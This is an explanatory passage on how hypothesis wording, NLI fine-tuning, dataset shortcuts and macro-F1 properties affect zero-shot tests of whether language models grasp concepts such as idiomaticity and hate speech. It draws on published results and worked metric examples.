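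The name of the negative class mattered too. Several of the datasets call harmless posts "neither", which makes little sense in the template. Ghilene and colleagues got their best results by replacing "neither" with "neutral speech".

### High scores with the wrong concept

Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection*, ran a test that is closer in form to the idiom check. They had one hypothesis at a time, dropped neutral, counted an entailment probability of at least 0.5 as a yes, and computed macro-F1 over two classes. They wrote 111 hypotheses and tried them with three models on four datasets. These scores are for Flan-T5-large, a model trained on instructions for many tasks including NLI, on FRENK, a set of Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people:

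| Hypothesis | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| This text contains hateful content | 0.718 |
| It contains hateful content | 0.658 |
| This text contains xenophobic content | 0.668 |
| This text is xenophobic | 0.558 |
| It contains xenophobic content | 0.530 |
| This text is racist | 0.679 |
| It is racist | 0.691 |

Changing "This text" to "It" in the hypothesis lowered the score for xenophobic content from 0.668 to 0.530, which is only slightly better than guessing. Someone who tested only the "It" wording could easily have concluded that the model hasn't learned the concept of xenophobia. But the same change slightly raised the score for "racist", so "This text" isn't always the better wording.

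Xenophobia is only part of what FRENK labels as hateful, which limits how well any xenophobia hypothesis can do. This limit is the same for all of them, so it can't explain why their results differ.

When the team split the comments by subject, some of the best hypotheses named the wrong group. On the comments about migrants, Flan-T5 scored 0.616 with "This text is hostile to migrants" and 0.751 with "This text is misandric", which means hostile to men. XLM-RoBERTa did best on these comments with "This text is hostile to lgbtq+ community", at 0.681. BART did best with the matching hypothesis, "hostile to migrants", at 0.647, but on the comments about LGBT people it scored almost as well with hypotheses about hostility to women or to men as with hostility to the LGBT community.

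These models plausibly respond to hostility in general, largely regardless of its target. If so, 0.751 is a poor measure of whether Flan-T5 has learned the concept of misandry. The wording of a hypothesis can therefore hide an ability that the model has, or make it seem to use a concept that it isn't using.

Yuzbashyan and colleagues also checked whether a hypothesis that works well on one dataset or model works well on others. The rankings of hypotheses were more similar across datasets for the same model than across models for the same dataset. The researchers advise keeping a successful hypothesis when the data changes but looking for a new one when the model changes. If each model needs its own wording, a concept test that gives every model the same sentence may look fair but favour whichever model that sentence suits.

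### Prompted models and idioms

Large prompted models don't need a hypothesis, but someone still has to choose the wording of the question. In *Sign of the Times*, Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-4, on idioms. Their default prompt gave the expression and its sentence, and asked for the letter "i" if the use was idiomatic or "l" if it was literal. Because the prompt names the expression, it is clear which part of the sentence is being judged as an idiom.

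They then varied the prompt for GPT-3.5 on the 916 English test sentences from the same competition that the idiom study used:

| Prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.739 |
| Adds that the model is an expert in language use | 0.635 |
| Adds the same role and replaces "literal" with "compositional" | 0.717 |
| Adds that the model is an expert in idiomatic language | 0.538 |
| Leaves out the instruction to return only one letter | 0.633 |

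Repeating the same prompt could change the score by up to 0.04, so the gap between 0.739 and 0.717 may be due to chance. The drop to 0.538 is five times as large as that variation. It is also strange, because telling the model that it is an expert on idioms should, if anything, help. Perhaps it made the model predict idioms too often, but a macro-F1 score alone isn't enough to confirm that.

Phelps and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to answers in the wrong format, which they counted as errors. But there were only 28 of these, 3% of the total, which seems too few to lower the score by 0.106, even allowing for variation between runs. The shorter prompt probably changed some of the valid answers as well.

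Other small changes had mixed effects. Stating that the sentence was in English lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.739 to 0.674. Translating the prompt into Galician for the Galician sentences raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score from 0.604 to 0.665 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.587 to 0.512, just as changes to the NLI templates helped one model and hurt another.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt, which means the test is no longer zero-shot, didn't help GPT-3.5 either. Its score across all three languages fell from 0.645 to 0.614.

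### Asking about meaning and asking for a label

The same paper comes close to comparing hypotheses about content with hypotheses about language. One of its datasets, FLUTE, has pairs of sentences, one with an idiom and one literal, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The other two, MAGPIE and the SemEval competition data, require the model to label a use as idiomatic or literal. These are macro-F1 scores with the default prompts:

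| Model | FLUTE: entailment | MAGPIE: labelling | SemEval: labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.956 | 0.456 | 0.452 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.602 | 0.483 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.820 | 0.559 | 0.645 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.924 | 0.721 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4 | 0.936 | 0.896 | 0.636 |
| Best system trained on the task | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.890 |

Flan-T5-XL scored 0.956, matching the best system trained on FLUTE, but only 0.452 when it had to label uses in the SemEval data. The second score alone would look like strong evidence that the model can't handle idioms.

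It would be too quick to put the whole gap down to the question, because a lot else differs between the datasets:

- **Language:** The SemEval score covers English, Portuguese and Galician, and FLUTE is entirely English. This can't explain everything, since MAGPIE is also in English and Flan-T5-XL scored 0.456 on it.
- **Sentences:** GPT-3 wrote the first drafts of the FLUTE sentences, which people then edited. The other datasets use naturally occurring text. A model may be able to solve some FLUTE pairs from the rest of the wording without knowing the idiom at all, as Phelps and colleagues acknowledge.
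- **Familiarity:** Flan-T5's training included MNLI and several other entailment datasets, so it had a lot of practice with FLUTE's type of question and its answers. Returning "i" or "l" was probably much less familiar.
- **Contamination:** FLUTE and MAGPIE are public with their labels, whereas the organisers of the competition released its test set without them. Phelps and colleagues can't rule out that some models saw test data in training.

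There is good evidence that models like Flan-T5 do better with wording that is familiar from their training. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had graduate students in language technology write 319 new instructions for existing tasks. For five models, accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower overall with the new instructions than with instructions from the models' training. Some drops were much larger, such as from 66.1% to 54.7% for one model on yes-or-no tasks. On seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one.

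The dataset also seems to have a large effect on the scores. With the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.896 on MAGPIE, so it could label idiomatic uses, but only 0.636 on SemEval. Some of that difference is due to language. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 0.739 on the English part of SemEval and 0.645 overall. The prompt also didn't mention the competition's convention for proper nouns, which may have contributed to the difference.

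The comparison shows that a model can do very well on one question about idioms and badly on another, so a model that fails to label idioms may still understand them. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from wording. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask the same model both questions about the same sentences. The models are also old, and Ibrahim and Zaki's score of 0.925 for sorting figurative language suggests that labelling has become much easier for current models.

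### Choosing a wording without looking at the answers

One way to handle sensitivity to wording is to try many hypotheses and keep the best. Yuzbashyan and colleagues did this when comparing their method with trained classifiers, taking the best of the 111 hypotheses for each model and dataset. On FRENK, BART's best score was 0.724, against 0.783 for a BERT classifier trained on FRENK and 0.694 for one trained on a different dataset. Finding the best hypothesis requires labels, so the test as a whole is no longer zero-shot, even though the model is still untrained on the concept. The highest of 111 scores will also be partly luck.

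Hypotheses can also be combined. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) looked at the errors a single hypothesis produced, then added supporting hypotheses to predict other aspects of the text. According to Yuzbashyan and colleagues, the best version was 79.4% accurate, compared with 76.6% for a model trained on labelled examples, though a badly worded supporting hypothesis could make the results worse. For idioms, a supporting hypothesis might be "Someone is digging for gold", which should hold for many literal uses of "gold mine" and few idiomatic ones.

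To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to change it while keeping everything else the same. Several studies do this. An experiment in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) keeps the premise, the hypothesis and the permitted answers fixed and changes only one sentence of instruction, which directs the model towards support for the hypothesis, evidence against it, or what the premise leaves open. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) puts the same entailment question about metaphors in five forms, some with "entailment" and "other" as the answers and some with "yes" and "no". *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) compares label names, written-out hypotheses and questions on the same 975 sentences, using three prompts with the same structure but different words.

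An idiom test could follow the same pattern with little extra work. Before seeing any scores, the researcher would write perhaps ten hypotheses, some about language and some about content. They would run all ten on the same sentences and report every score, not just the highest. If all ten scores were near 0.5, the wording would be a much less convincing explanation for the model's poor results. If they ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, as the hate speech hypotheses did, the 0.51 and 0.50 in the idiom study would mostly reflect an unlucky choice of words.

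## What training on NLI data adds and removes

Even a well-worded hypothesis doesn't test a pretrained model directly. It tests an NLI model, whose weights changed during the training on MNLI. If an NLI model can't tell idiomatic sentences from literal ones, the fault may lie in any of three places:

- **Pretraining:** The model never learned the concept from ordinary text.
- **NLI training:** The pretrained model had the concept, but the later training weakened it or rewarded answers that don't depend on it.
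- **The gap between the tasks:** The NLI model has the concept and gives a correct NLI answer, but the dataset counts that answer as wrong.

The idiom study's conclusion requires the first explanation, but a near-chance score fits all three.

*Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the gap between the tasks. One of its datasets consists of requests to a voice assistant, such as "make me a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4". The correct label was booking a restaurant, but a model trained on MNLI gave "i want to book a restaurant" an entailment probability of only 0.012. The probability was 0.918 when "place" replaced "restaurant". The low probability for "restaurant" is defensible as NLI, because a party of four might want a hotel. The model also seems to connect restaurants with eating, since the probability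 for "restaurant" rose to 0.797 when the researchers changed the request to mention eating.

### BERT without NLI training

One way to separate the effects of pretraining and NLI training is to test a model on the same task before and after NLI training. This is usually awkward because a pretrained model has no built-in way of answering. BERT has one because it was pretrained both to fill in blanks and to predict whether one of two passages followed the other in the original document. Ma and colleagues used this next-sentence prediction in place of entailment. They paired each text with sentences such as "It is related with sports" and chose the label whose sentence BERT scored as most likely to appear next to the text.

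The evaluation covered the three tasks from Yin and colleagues' study and three more: sorting news articles into four categories (AG's News), film reviews into positive and negative (SST-2), and voice assistant requests into seven types by purpose (Snips). Scores are accuracy in percent, except for the emotion and situation tasks, which are scored by weighted F1.

| Method | Yahoo topics | AG's News | SST-2 | Snips | Emotion | Situation |
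|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common label | 10.0 | 25.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| BERT without NLI training, text first | 50.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
| BERT without NLI training, label sentence first | 53.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| BERT trained on MNLI (best overall run) | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |

With the label sentence first, BERT without NLI training beat the best MNLI run on five of the six datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that next-sentence prediction had already taught BERT much about topic and sentiment, and that training on a limited set of NLI pairs may have weakened that knowledge. If so, an NLI model's score can understate what the model learned in pretraining.

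The comparison is less damning for NLI than it looks, however. The lead on SST-2 depends on the template:

| Hypotheses for SST-2 | BERT without NLI training | BERT trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| The movie is great / terrible | 79.7 | 67.5 |
| The movie is good / bad | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| The person feels good / bad | 69.3 | 78.3 |

On Yahoo, the NLI models used dictionary definitions as well as label names, while next-sentence prediction used only the names. Dropping the definitions raised Yin and colleagues' MNLI score by more than five points, and a similar gain would eliminate the best NLI run's four-point deficit. The situation scores are weak evidence either way, because next-sentence prediction accepted at least six labels per text on average, while most texts had about one.

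Aarab also compared BERT before and after NLI training and got the opposite result. BERT-large had an average macro-F1 of 0.30 across the 22 datasets without NLI training and 0.53 with it. On sentiment, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.79. But Aarab turned the text and the label into vectors and measured their similarity instead of using next-sentence prediction, and BERT's pretraining doesn't train it to make those vectors similar. So the same kind of pretrained model can look competent or almost useless depending on how a researcher gets an answer from it.

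NLI training adds a convenient way to get answers from a model, but these results don't establish how much it adds to the model's grasp of the labels. Researchers also can't repeat Ma and colleagues' comparison exactly on the models in the idiom study, because BART and RoBERTa were not pretrained on next-sentence prediction.

### The same training gives different models

Ma and colleagues also trained BERT on MNLI five times, varying the random seed, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They kept only runs that did well on MNLI, then tried them on classification:

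| Dataset | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 0.3 |
| Yahoo topics | 26.9 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| AG's News | 50.0 | 77.7 | 63.7 | 11.0 |
| SST-2 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 2.0 |
| Snips | 68.4 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.9 |
| Emotion | 15.7 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 2.0 |
| Situation | 14.5 | 18.7 | 16.2 | 1.5 |

(The MNLI scores are high for such a small model because the team merged neutral with contradiction, which makes the task easier. They aren't comparable with the 90% that BART-large and RoBERTa-large reach with three answers.)

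The five models were almost equally good at NLI, but the best was nearly twice as accurate as the worst on Yahoo. A researcher who downloads a released model gets a single run and can't tell from its MNLI accuracy whether it is one of the better runs for the task at hand. Someone with the worst run would conclude that BERT knows much less about topics than someone with the best run would, even though all five runs started from the same pretrained weights.

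Some of this spread may come from the different training settings, but chance alone can produce a large spread. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI that differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifying layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

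Training on a smaller NLI dataset makes zero-shot accuracy less reliable. When Ma and colleagues trained BERT on RTE five times, its accuracy on AG's News ranged from 9.1% to 46.4%. Always choosing the same category would have scored 25%.

The instability shrinks if researchers use some labelled classification data to decide when to stop training. When Ma and colleagues did this with half of the Yahoo topics and tested on the other half, their five runs scored between 44.2 and 51.7. But this method requires labels for related categories, which may not exist for an abstract concept such as idiomaticity.

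It is unclear how far these results apply to idioms. The spread was large for topics but small for sentiment, and there is no obvious way to tell whether idioms would behave more like topics or sentiment. The experiments also used BERT-base, a 2018 model about a third the size of RoBERTa-large, and larger models may be more stable. The idiom study tested two NLI models, and both scored about 0.5, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than if it had tested only one. But both models learned NLI from the same dataset, so they may share its flaws.

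### Word overlap

NLI models can learn shortcuts from their training data, patterns that usually give the right answer without the reasoning the task is supposed to require. One shortcut is to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 MNLI training pairs with this overlap were labeled entailment and only 261 were not.

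The HANS dataset has 30,000 sentence pairs for testing whether models rely on word overlap as a shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. BERT trained on MNLI got nearly every pair right when the shortcut worked, but its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object like this. Three linguists who took the test averaged 97%, so the pairs aren't unreasonably hard.

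This result suggests that a model can fail an NLI test for a concept it has learned. The same pretrained BERT had done well in earlier experiments on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that the relatively brief training on MNLI had removed this ability. They attributed the failure to MNLI having too few examples showing the model that the distinction matters for entailment. The idiom study's reasoning would still take a score of 0% as proof that BERT had no concept of subject and object.

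Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to the training data made BERT do very well on HANS. BERT may partly have memorised the sentence patterns, because it handled some patterns left out of the added pairs well and others not at all. Still, the same pretrained model went from near-total failure to success after a fairly small change to the NLI data.

It is less clear whether NLI training also erases knowledge. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that further training mostly changes BERT's top layers and doesn't cause "catastrophic forgetting" of linguistic phenomena. Two later studies found more loss using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal representations. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) reports that MNLI training reduces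 linguistic information in the higher layers, and that RoBERTa starts losing it in lower layers than BERT does. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) reports that large datasets such as MNLI have a much bigger effect than small ones. Losses near the top could matter for a concept test because the classifying layer gets its input there, but information about idioms may not behave like information about grammar.

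### Cues in the hypothesis alone

The other shortcut is to ignore the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on MNLI hypotheses without the premises. It got 53.9% right, compared with 35.4% for a baseline that always chooses the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 55.5% with a different classifier, and found that classifiers trained without the premises beat the same kind of baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

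This is possible because workers writing hypotheses fall into habits. In SNLI, an older dataset whose hypotheses were collected the same way, a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks is paired with the contradictory hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding a "not" is a quick way to contradict something, so words like "no", "never" and "nothing" become strong signs of contradiction. Researchers are still trying to train NLI models out of relying on such signs, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

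On an NLI benchmark, such cues make models look better than they are. In a concept test with one hypothesis, the wording is the same for every sentence, so it can't help the model separate idiomatic sentences from literal ones. It can only shift all the answers in the same direction. For example, the model might lean towards contradiction for "This text contains no figurative language" whatever the sentence is. If the shift is large enough, every sentence ends up on the same side of the decision threshold, even if the idiomatic ones still get slightly different scores.

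A cue of this kind can favour one label over another. Ma and colleagues noticed that their NLI models often labelled negative film reviews as positive. They suggest this is because "great", the word in the positive hypothesis, is much more common in NLI data than "terrible".

Single words in the premise can also mislead a model. The request "rate current essay a zero" should match "i want to rate a book" better than the hypotheses for other purposes, but a model trained on FEVER gave that hypothesis an entailment probability of 0.140 and chose another label. When "one" replaced "zero", the probability rose to 0.627 and the model chose the right label. In FEVER, "zero" appears in 407 pairs where the evidence refutes the claim and 122 where the evidence supports it.

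### Shuffled words and debiased models

If NLI models mostly match words, word order shouldn't affect their accuracy much. Ma and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the words of each input. The model trained on MNLI gained 1.6 points of accuracy on Yahoo and 2.7 on AG's News, but lost 6.4 on SST-2. The model trained on FEVER lost 7.2 on Yahoo and 9.5 on SST-2.

Stable accuracy after shuffling is weaker evidence of shallow processing than it may seem. A person could probably sort many shuffled news stories into sports and business too, because the words alone indicate the topic. On Yahoo, only 54.8% of the MNLI model's answers stayed the same after shuffling, so word order affected the answers without making them more accurate. In a concept test, two runs with the same score may therefore disagree about a large share of the sentences, and a paper that reports only the score will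 not show this.

Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of reducing the model's reliance on word overlap:

- **Data augmentation** adds training pairs with altered syntax, such as pairs that swap the subject and object.
- **Reweighting** gives less weight to training pairs that a model looking only at word overlap already gets right.
- **Bias product** trains the NLI model in combination with an overlap-only model, so that the NLI model has to learn what overlap can't explain.

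| Training | HANS | Yahoo topics | AG's News | Snips | SST-2 | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 53.0 | 49.1 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| With data augmentation | 67.3 | 47.3 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 73.1 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| With reweighting | 64.5 | 43.4 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
| With bias product | 65.4 | 48.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 69.8 | 23.0 | 22.3 |

All three methods raised the HANS score, where guessing would give 50, but lowered the scores on Yahoo, AG's News and Snips. Ma and colleagues saw no improvement in classification beyond negligible gains on emotion and situation. If they are right, an NLI model that passes a test for shortcuts isn't necessarily better suited to testing concepts.

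But the first row of the table is the best overall MNLI run. The five ordinary runs averaged 39.0 on Yahoo and 63.7 on AG's News, and all three debiased models beat both averages. The gain on situation from 14.5 to 23.5 is also hard to dismiss, because no ordinary run scored above 18.7. There appears to be only one run per debiasing method, and results vary so much between runs that the experiment can't show whether debiasing helps classification, hurts it or has no effect.

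### Training on many more tasks

If NLI data looks too little like classification data, one remedy is to add classification data. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* that the workers who wrote NLI hypotheses were never asked for sentences like "This text is about topic X". The researchers combined about 885,000 pairs from five NLI datasets with about 52,000 texts from 28 other datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, emotion, toxicity, topics and spam.

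They turned labelled texts into NLI pairs by writing a plain-language hypothesis for each label, such as "This app review text expresses positive sentiment". Each text appeared twice in the training data, once with its correct hypothesis (entailment) and once with a randomly chosen wrong one (not entailment). They used at most 500 texts per label so that no dataset would dominate.

To estimate how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained 28 versions, each without one of the classification datasets, and tested each on the dataset left out of its training. On average, these versions did 9.4% better than a model trained only on the five NLI datasets. Training on the extra tasks lowered performance on a few datasets. One smaller model got worse at financial sentiment, probably because that dataset has a neutral category and most of the other sentiment datasets have only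 positive and negative.

The 9.4% probably overstates the benefit for a completely new concept. A model trained without one set of reviews has still been trained on several others labelled positive or negative, so it has had many examples of the concept. The average therefore mixes the benefit of training on classification hypotheses with the benefit of having learned nearly the same labels from other datasets. *ConEntail* (2022) describes a similar approach with 47 training datasets and nine separate test datasets, which raises the same question about how different the test tasks are from the training tasks.

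### Is a universal classifier still zero-shot?

Under Yin and colleagues' strict definition, whether a classifier is zero-shot depends on the concept. The one that Laurer and colleagues recommend for general use was trained on up to 500 labelled examples of each class, so it isn't zero-shot for positive sentiment or toxicity. It apparently is for idiomaticity, since none of the kinds of task Laurer and colleagues list involves idioms. Hostility towards men is an intermediate case. It may have no label of its own in the training data, but a model could detect much of it using what it has learned about toxic comments.

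This problem also affects benchmarks. Aarab left out models whose developers list the benchmark's datasets as training data, but notes that undocumented overlap may remain and that the datasets may appear in some models' pretraining text.

Even when such a classifier is zero-shot for idioms, a high score would be weaker evidence of what the model learned in pretraining, because the additional tasks might have taught it something useful for recognising idioms. Unfamiliar hypotheses would also be a less likely explanation for a low score, because the model has been trained on many hypotheses.

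The most informative comparison would be between an NLI-only model and a universal classifier built on the same pretrained model. If only the universal classifier could recognise idioms, and its training data contained no idiom labels, the NLI-only model probably didn't fail for lack of knowledge from pretraining. If both failed, a gap in that knowledge would be a more likely explanation, but a poor hypothesis could also be the cause. The NLI classifier that did badly on figurative language in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison also came from Laurer and probably had similar training, so training on more tasks evidently doesn't guarantee success on this kind of concept.

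Training for a particular field doesn't guarantee success either. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) reports an F1 close to zero on left-wing texts for DEBATE, a zero-shot model built for political documents. That score is poor evidence that DEBATE has no concept of left-wing economics, because the model may have favoured the other labels.

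### Is NLI training needed at all?

Newer models can classify without NLI training. The smallest Qwen3 reranker in Aarab's comparison, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.61, slightly above every NLI classifier, although it was trained to judge search results. It is also much newer, so the difference doesn't show that training on search results is better than training on NLI.

Among the NLI classifiers, those that were better at NLI were also better at zero-shot classification, and the relationship was almost linear. Aarab measured NLI ability with AUC, the probability that a random entailment pair gets a higher score than a random pair of another kind. This result is compatible with the five runs that did equally well on MNLI but very differently on topics, because Aarab compared models of different sizes and designs and averaged his own over three training runs. Choosing a model that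 is clearly better at NLI should help on average, but when models are about equally good at NLI, their NLI scores aren't enough to pick the best one for a concept test.

Embedding models showed no clear relationship between NLI scores and classification scores. Their NLI scores were all similar, but their classification scores varied widely. A low zero-shot score from one of them would therefore be hard to attribute to poor NLI ability.

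*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares BART-large-MNLI, six prompted language models and two models trained specifically for the task, using 900 Reddit comments responding to misinformation. The two task-specific models outperformed the prompted ones. The prompted models may still have had the relevant concepts, because labelled examples also teach a model the labelling rules of a particular dataset, such as the idiom competition's rule for proper nouns, which a zero-shot model has to guess.

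## What macro-F1 measures and where chance lies

The idiom study's macro-F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.50 may not be the result of guessing, even though they look like it. A model that ranks every idiomatic sentence above every literal one can also score 0.50, and a model that ignores the sentences can score as little as 0.23.

### From four counts to one score

Suppose a test set has 40 idiomatic and 60 literal sentences, and a model answers "idiomatic" 50 times. A confusion matrix shows how the answers match the labels:

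| | Model answers "idiomatic" | Model answers "literal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic sentences | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Literal sentences | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's answers for a class that are correct. For the idiomatic class it is 30/50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the class that the model finds, here 30/40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one:

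$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers for the class}}{\text{all answers for the class} + \text{size of the class}}$$

This gives 60/90, or 0.67, for the idiomatic class and 80/110, or 0.73, for the literal class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{idiomatic}) + F_1(\text{literal})}{2} = 0.70$$

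The model's accuracy is also 0.70. The two measures differ when a model performs poorly on a small class. If 90 of the 100 sentences were literal, a model that always answered "literal" would have an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro-F1 of 0.47, because its F1 on the idiomatic class would be zero.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues chose macro-F1 for the idiom competition because the classes are unequal. The imbalance is mild in the development split, where 45% of the sentences are idiomatic, so accuracy and macro-F1 will be close unless the model strongly favours one answer.

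Macro-F1 depends on the class balance, even though it gives each class equal weight. Take a model that answers "idiomatic" for 60% of idiomatic sentences and 40% of literal ones. If half the sentences are idiomatic, its macro-F1 is 0.60. If a tenth are, its macro-F1 drops to 0.48, although the model is just as good at telling the two apart. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro recall, the average of each class's recall, doesn't depend on the class balance. In this example, it is 0.60 in both cases.

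### Two formulas with the same name

Some researchers compute "macro-F1" differently, by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that this version is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores and can be higher by up to 0.5.

In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 cases right. Averaging the class scores gives 0.02, as one would expect for a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time. The other formula gives 0.505, because the classifier has perfect recall on one class and perfect precision on the other. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the class scores, which is also the more common definition and the one used below.

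Papers often omit the formula they used. Opitz looked at 42 overview papers for classification tasks at SemEval, the competition series that includes the idiom task, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula. Jakhotiya and colleagues don't give one either.

### What guessing scores

Guessing is label-blind when a model's answers are statistically independent of the true labels. Flipping a coin and always answering yes are both label-blind. Answering yes to every sentence with more than 20 words is also label-blind if sentence length is independent of idiomaticity.

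Let $p$ be the share of sentences that are positive (here, idiomatic) and $q$ the share to which the model answers yes. If the answers are independent of the labels, a share $pq$ of all sentences will be correct yes answers. Putting this into the formula for F1 gives the expected score for the positive class, and the same reasoning works for the negative class:

$$F_1(\text{positive}) = \frac{2pq}{p+q} \qquad F_1(\text{negative}) = \frac{2(1-p)(1-q)}{2-p-q}$$

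These values are very slightly off for small test sets. Each class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares, $p$ and $q$ for the positive class and $1-p$ and $1-q$ for the negative. A harmonic mean is never larger than the average, so the two scores are at most $(p+q)/2$ and $(2-p-q)/2$. These bounds add to 1, so macro-F1, the average of the two scores, is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only when $q = p$, which means the model answers yes exactly as often as the concept is present.

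| Positive sentences | Yes answers | Expected macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.23 |
| 45% (idiom development split) | 100% | 0.31 |
| 45% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 45% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 45% | 0% | 0.35 |

Chance is therefore a range of scores up to 0.5, though a lucky guesser can score slightly higher. To test whether a particular model beat chance, a researcher should compare its score with that of guessing at the same yes rate. An easy way is to keep the model's answers, shuffle the labels thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as high as the real one.

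Comparing a model's score with random guessing at the same yes rate can change the conclusion. Suppose a model answers yes to only 74 of the 739 development sentences, and 57 of those 74 are idiomatic. Its macro-F1 is 0.50. Random guessing at that yes rate would score about 0.42 and almost never reach 0.50, so the model has picked up something related to idiomaticity.

If the idiom study by Jakhotiya and colleagues used the development split, the table shows that neither model gave the same answer to every sentence, since that would have scored 0.31 or 0.35. A guessing model has an expected score of 0.49 or more only if it answers yes to between 31% and 60% of the sentences. So either the models gave a fairly even mix of answers with little relation to the labels, or their answers were lopsided but somewhat related to the labels.

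### A model that always gave the same answer

In *Few-Shot Cross-Lingual Stance Detection with Sentiment-Based Pre-Training*, Hardalov, Arora and colleagues (2021) describe a real model that kept giving the same answer. They wanted to detect whether a text is for or against something, and began with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual pretrained model, without any NLI training. They put each text into a template with a blank and chose the label to which the model assigned the highest probability of filling it.

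Two of their 15 datasets have only two labels, "favor" and "against". Both contain Swiss political candidates' answers to policy questions, one in German and the other in French. The model's macro-F1 was 0.331 on the German set and 0.313 on the French one, while random guessing scored 0.501 and 0.502.

The researchers report that the model always predicted a single class. For a model that always answers yes, macro-F1 simplifies to $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of examples whose correct label is yes. The two scores therefore depend only on how common the predicted label was, which works out to about 49% of the German test set and 46% of the French one.

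Hardalov and colleagues conclude that the model, given only a template, "has no prior knowledge of how to solve the tasks." The scores don't establish this, because a strong preference for one word would hide any difference in how the model responds to the texts.

### A perfect ranking that scores 0.50

Here are three imaginary models, each tested on 100 idiomatic and 100 literal sentences:

| Model | Yes to idiomatic sentences | Yes to literal sentences | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
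|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Too strict | 17 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.50 |
| Too lenient | 100 | 83 | 0.585 | 0.50 |

Suppose the strict model gives every idiomatic sentence a higher entailment probability than any literal one, but only 17 idiomatic sentences exceed the decision threshold. Its F1 is then 34/117, or 0.29, on the idiomatic class and 200/283, or 0.71, on the literal class, which averages to 0.50. The lenient model may rank the sentences just as well but have too low a threshold.

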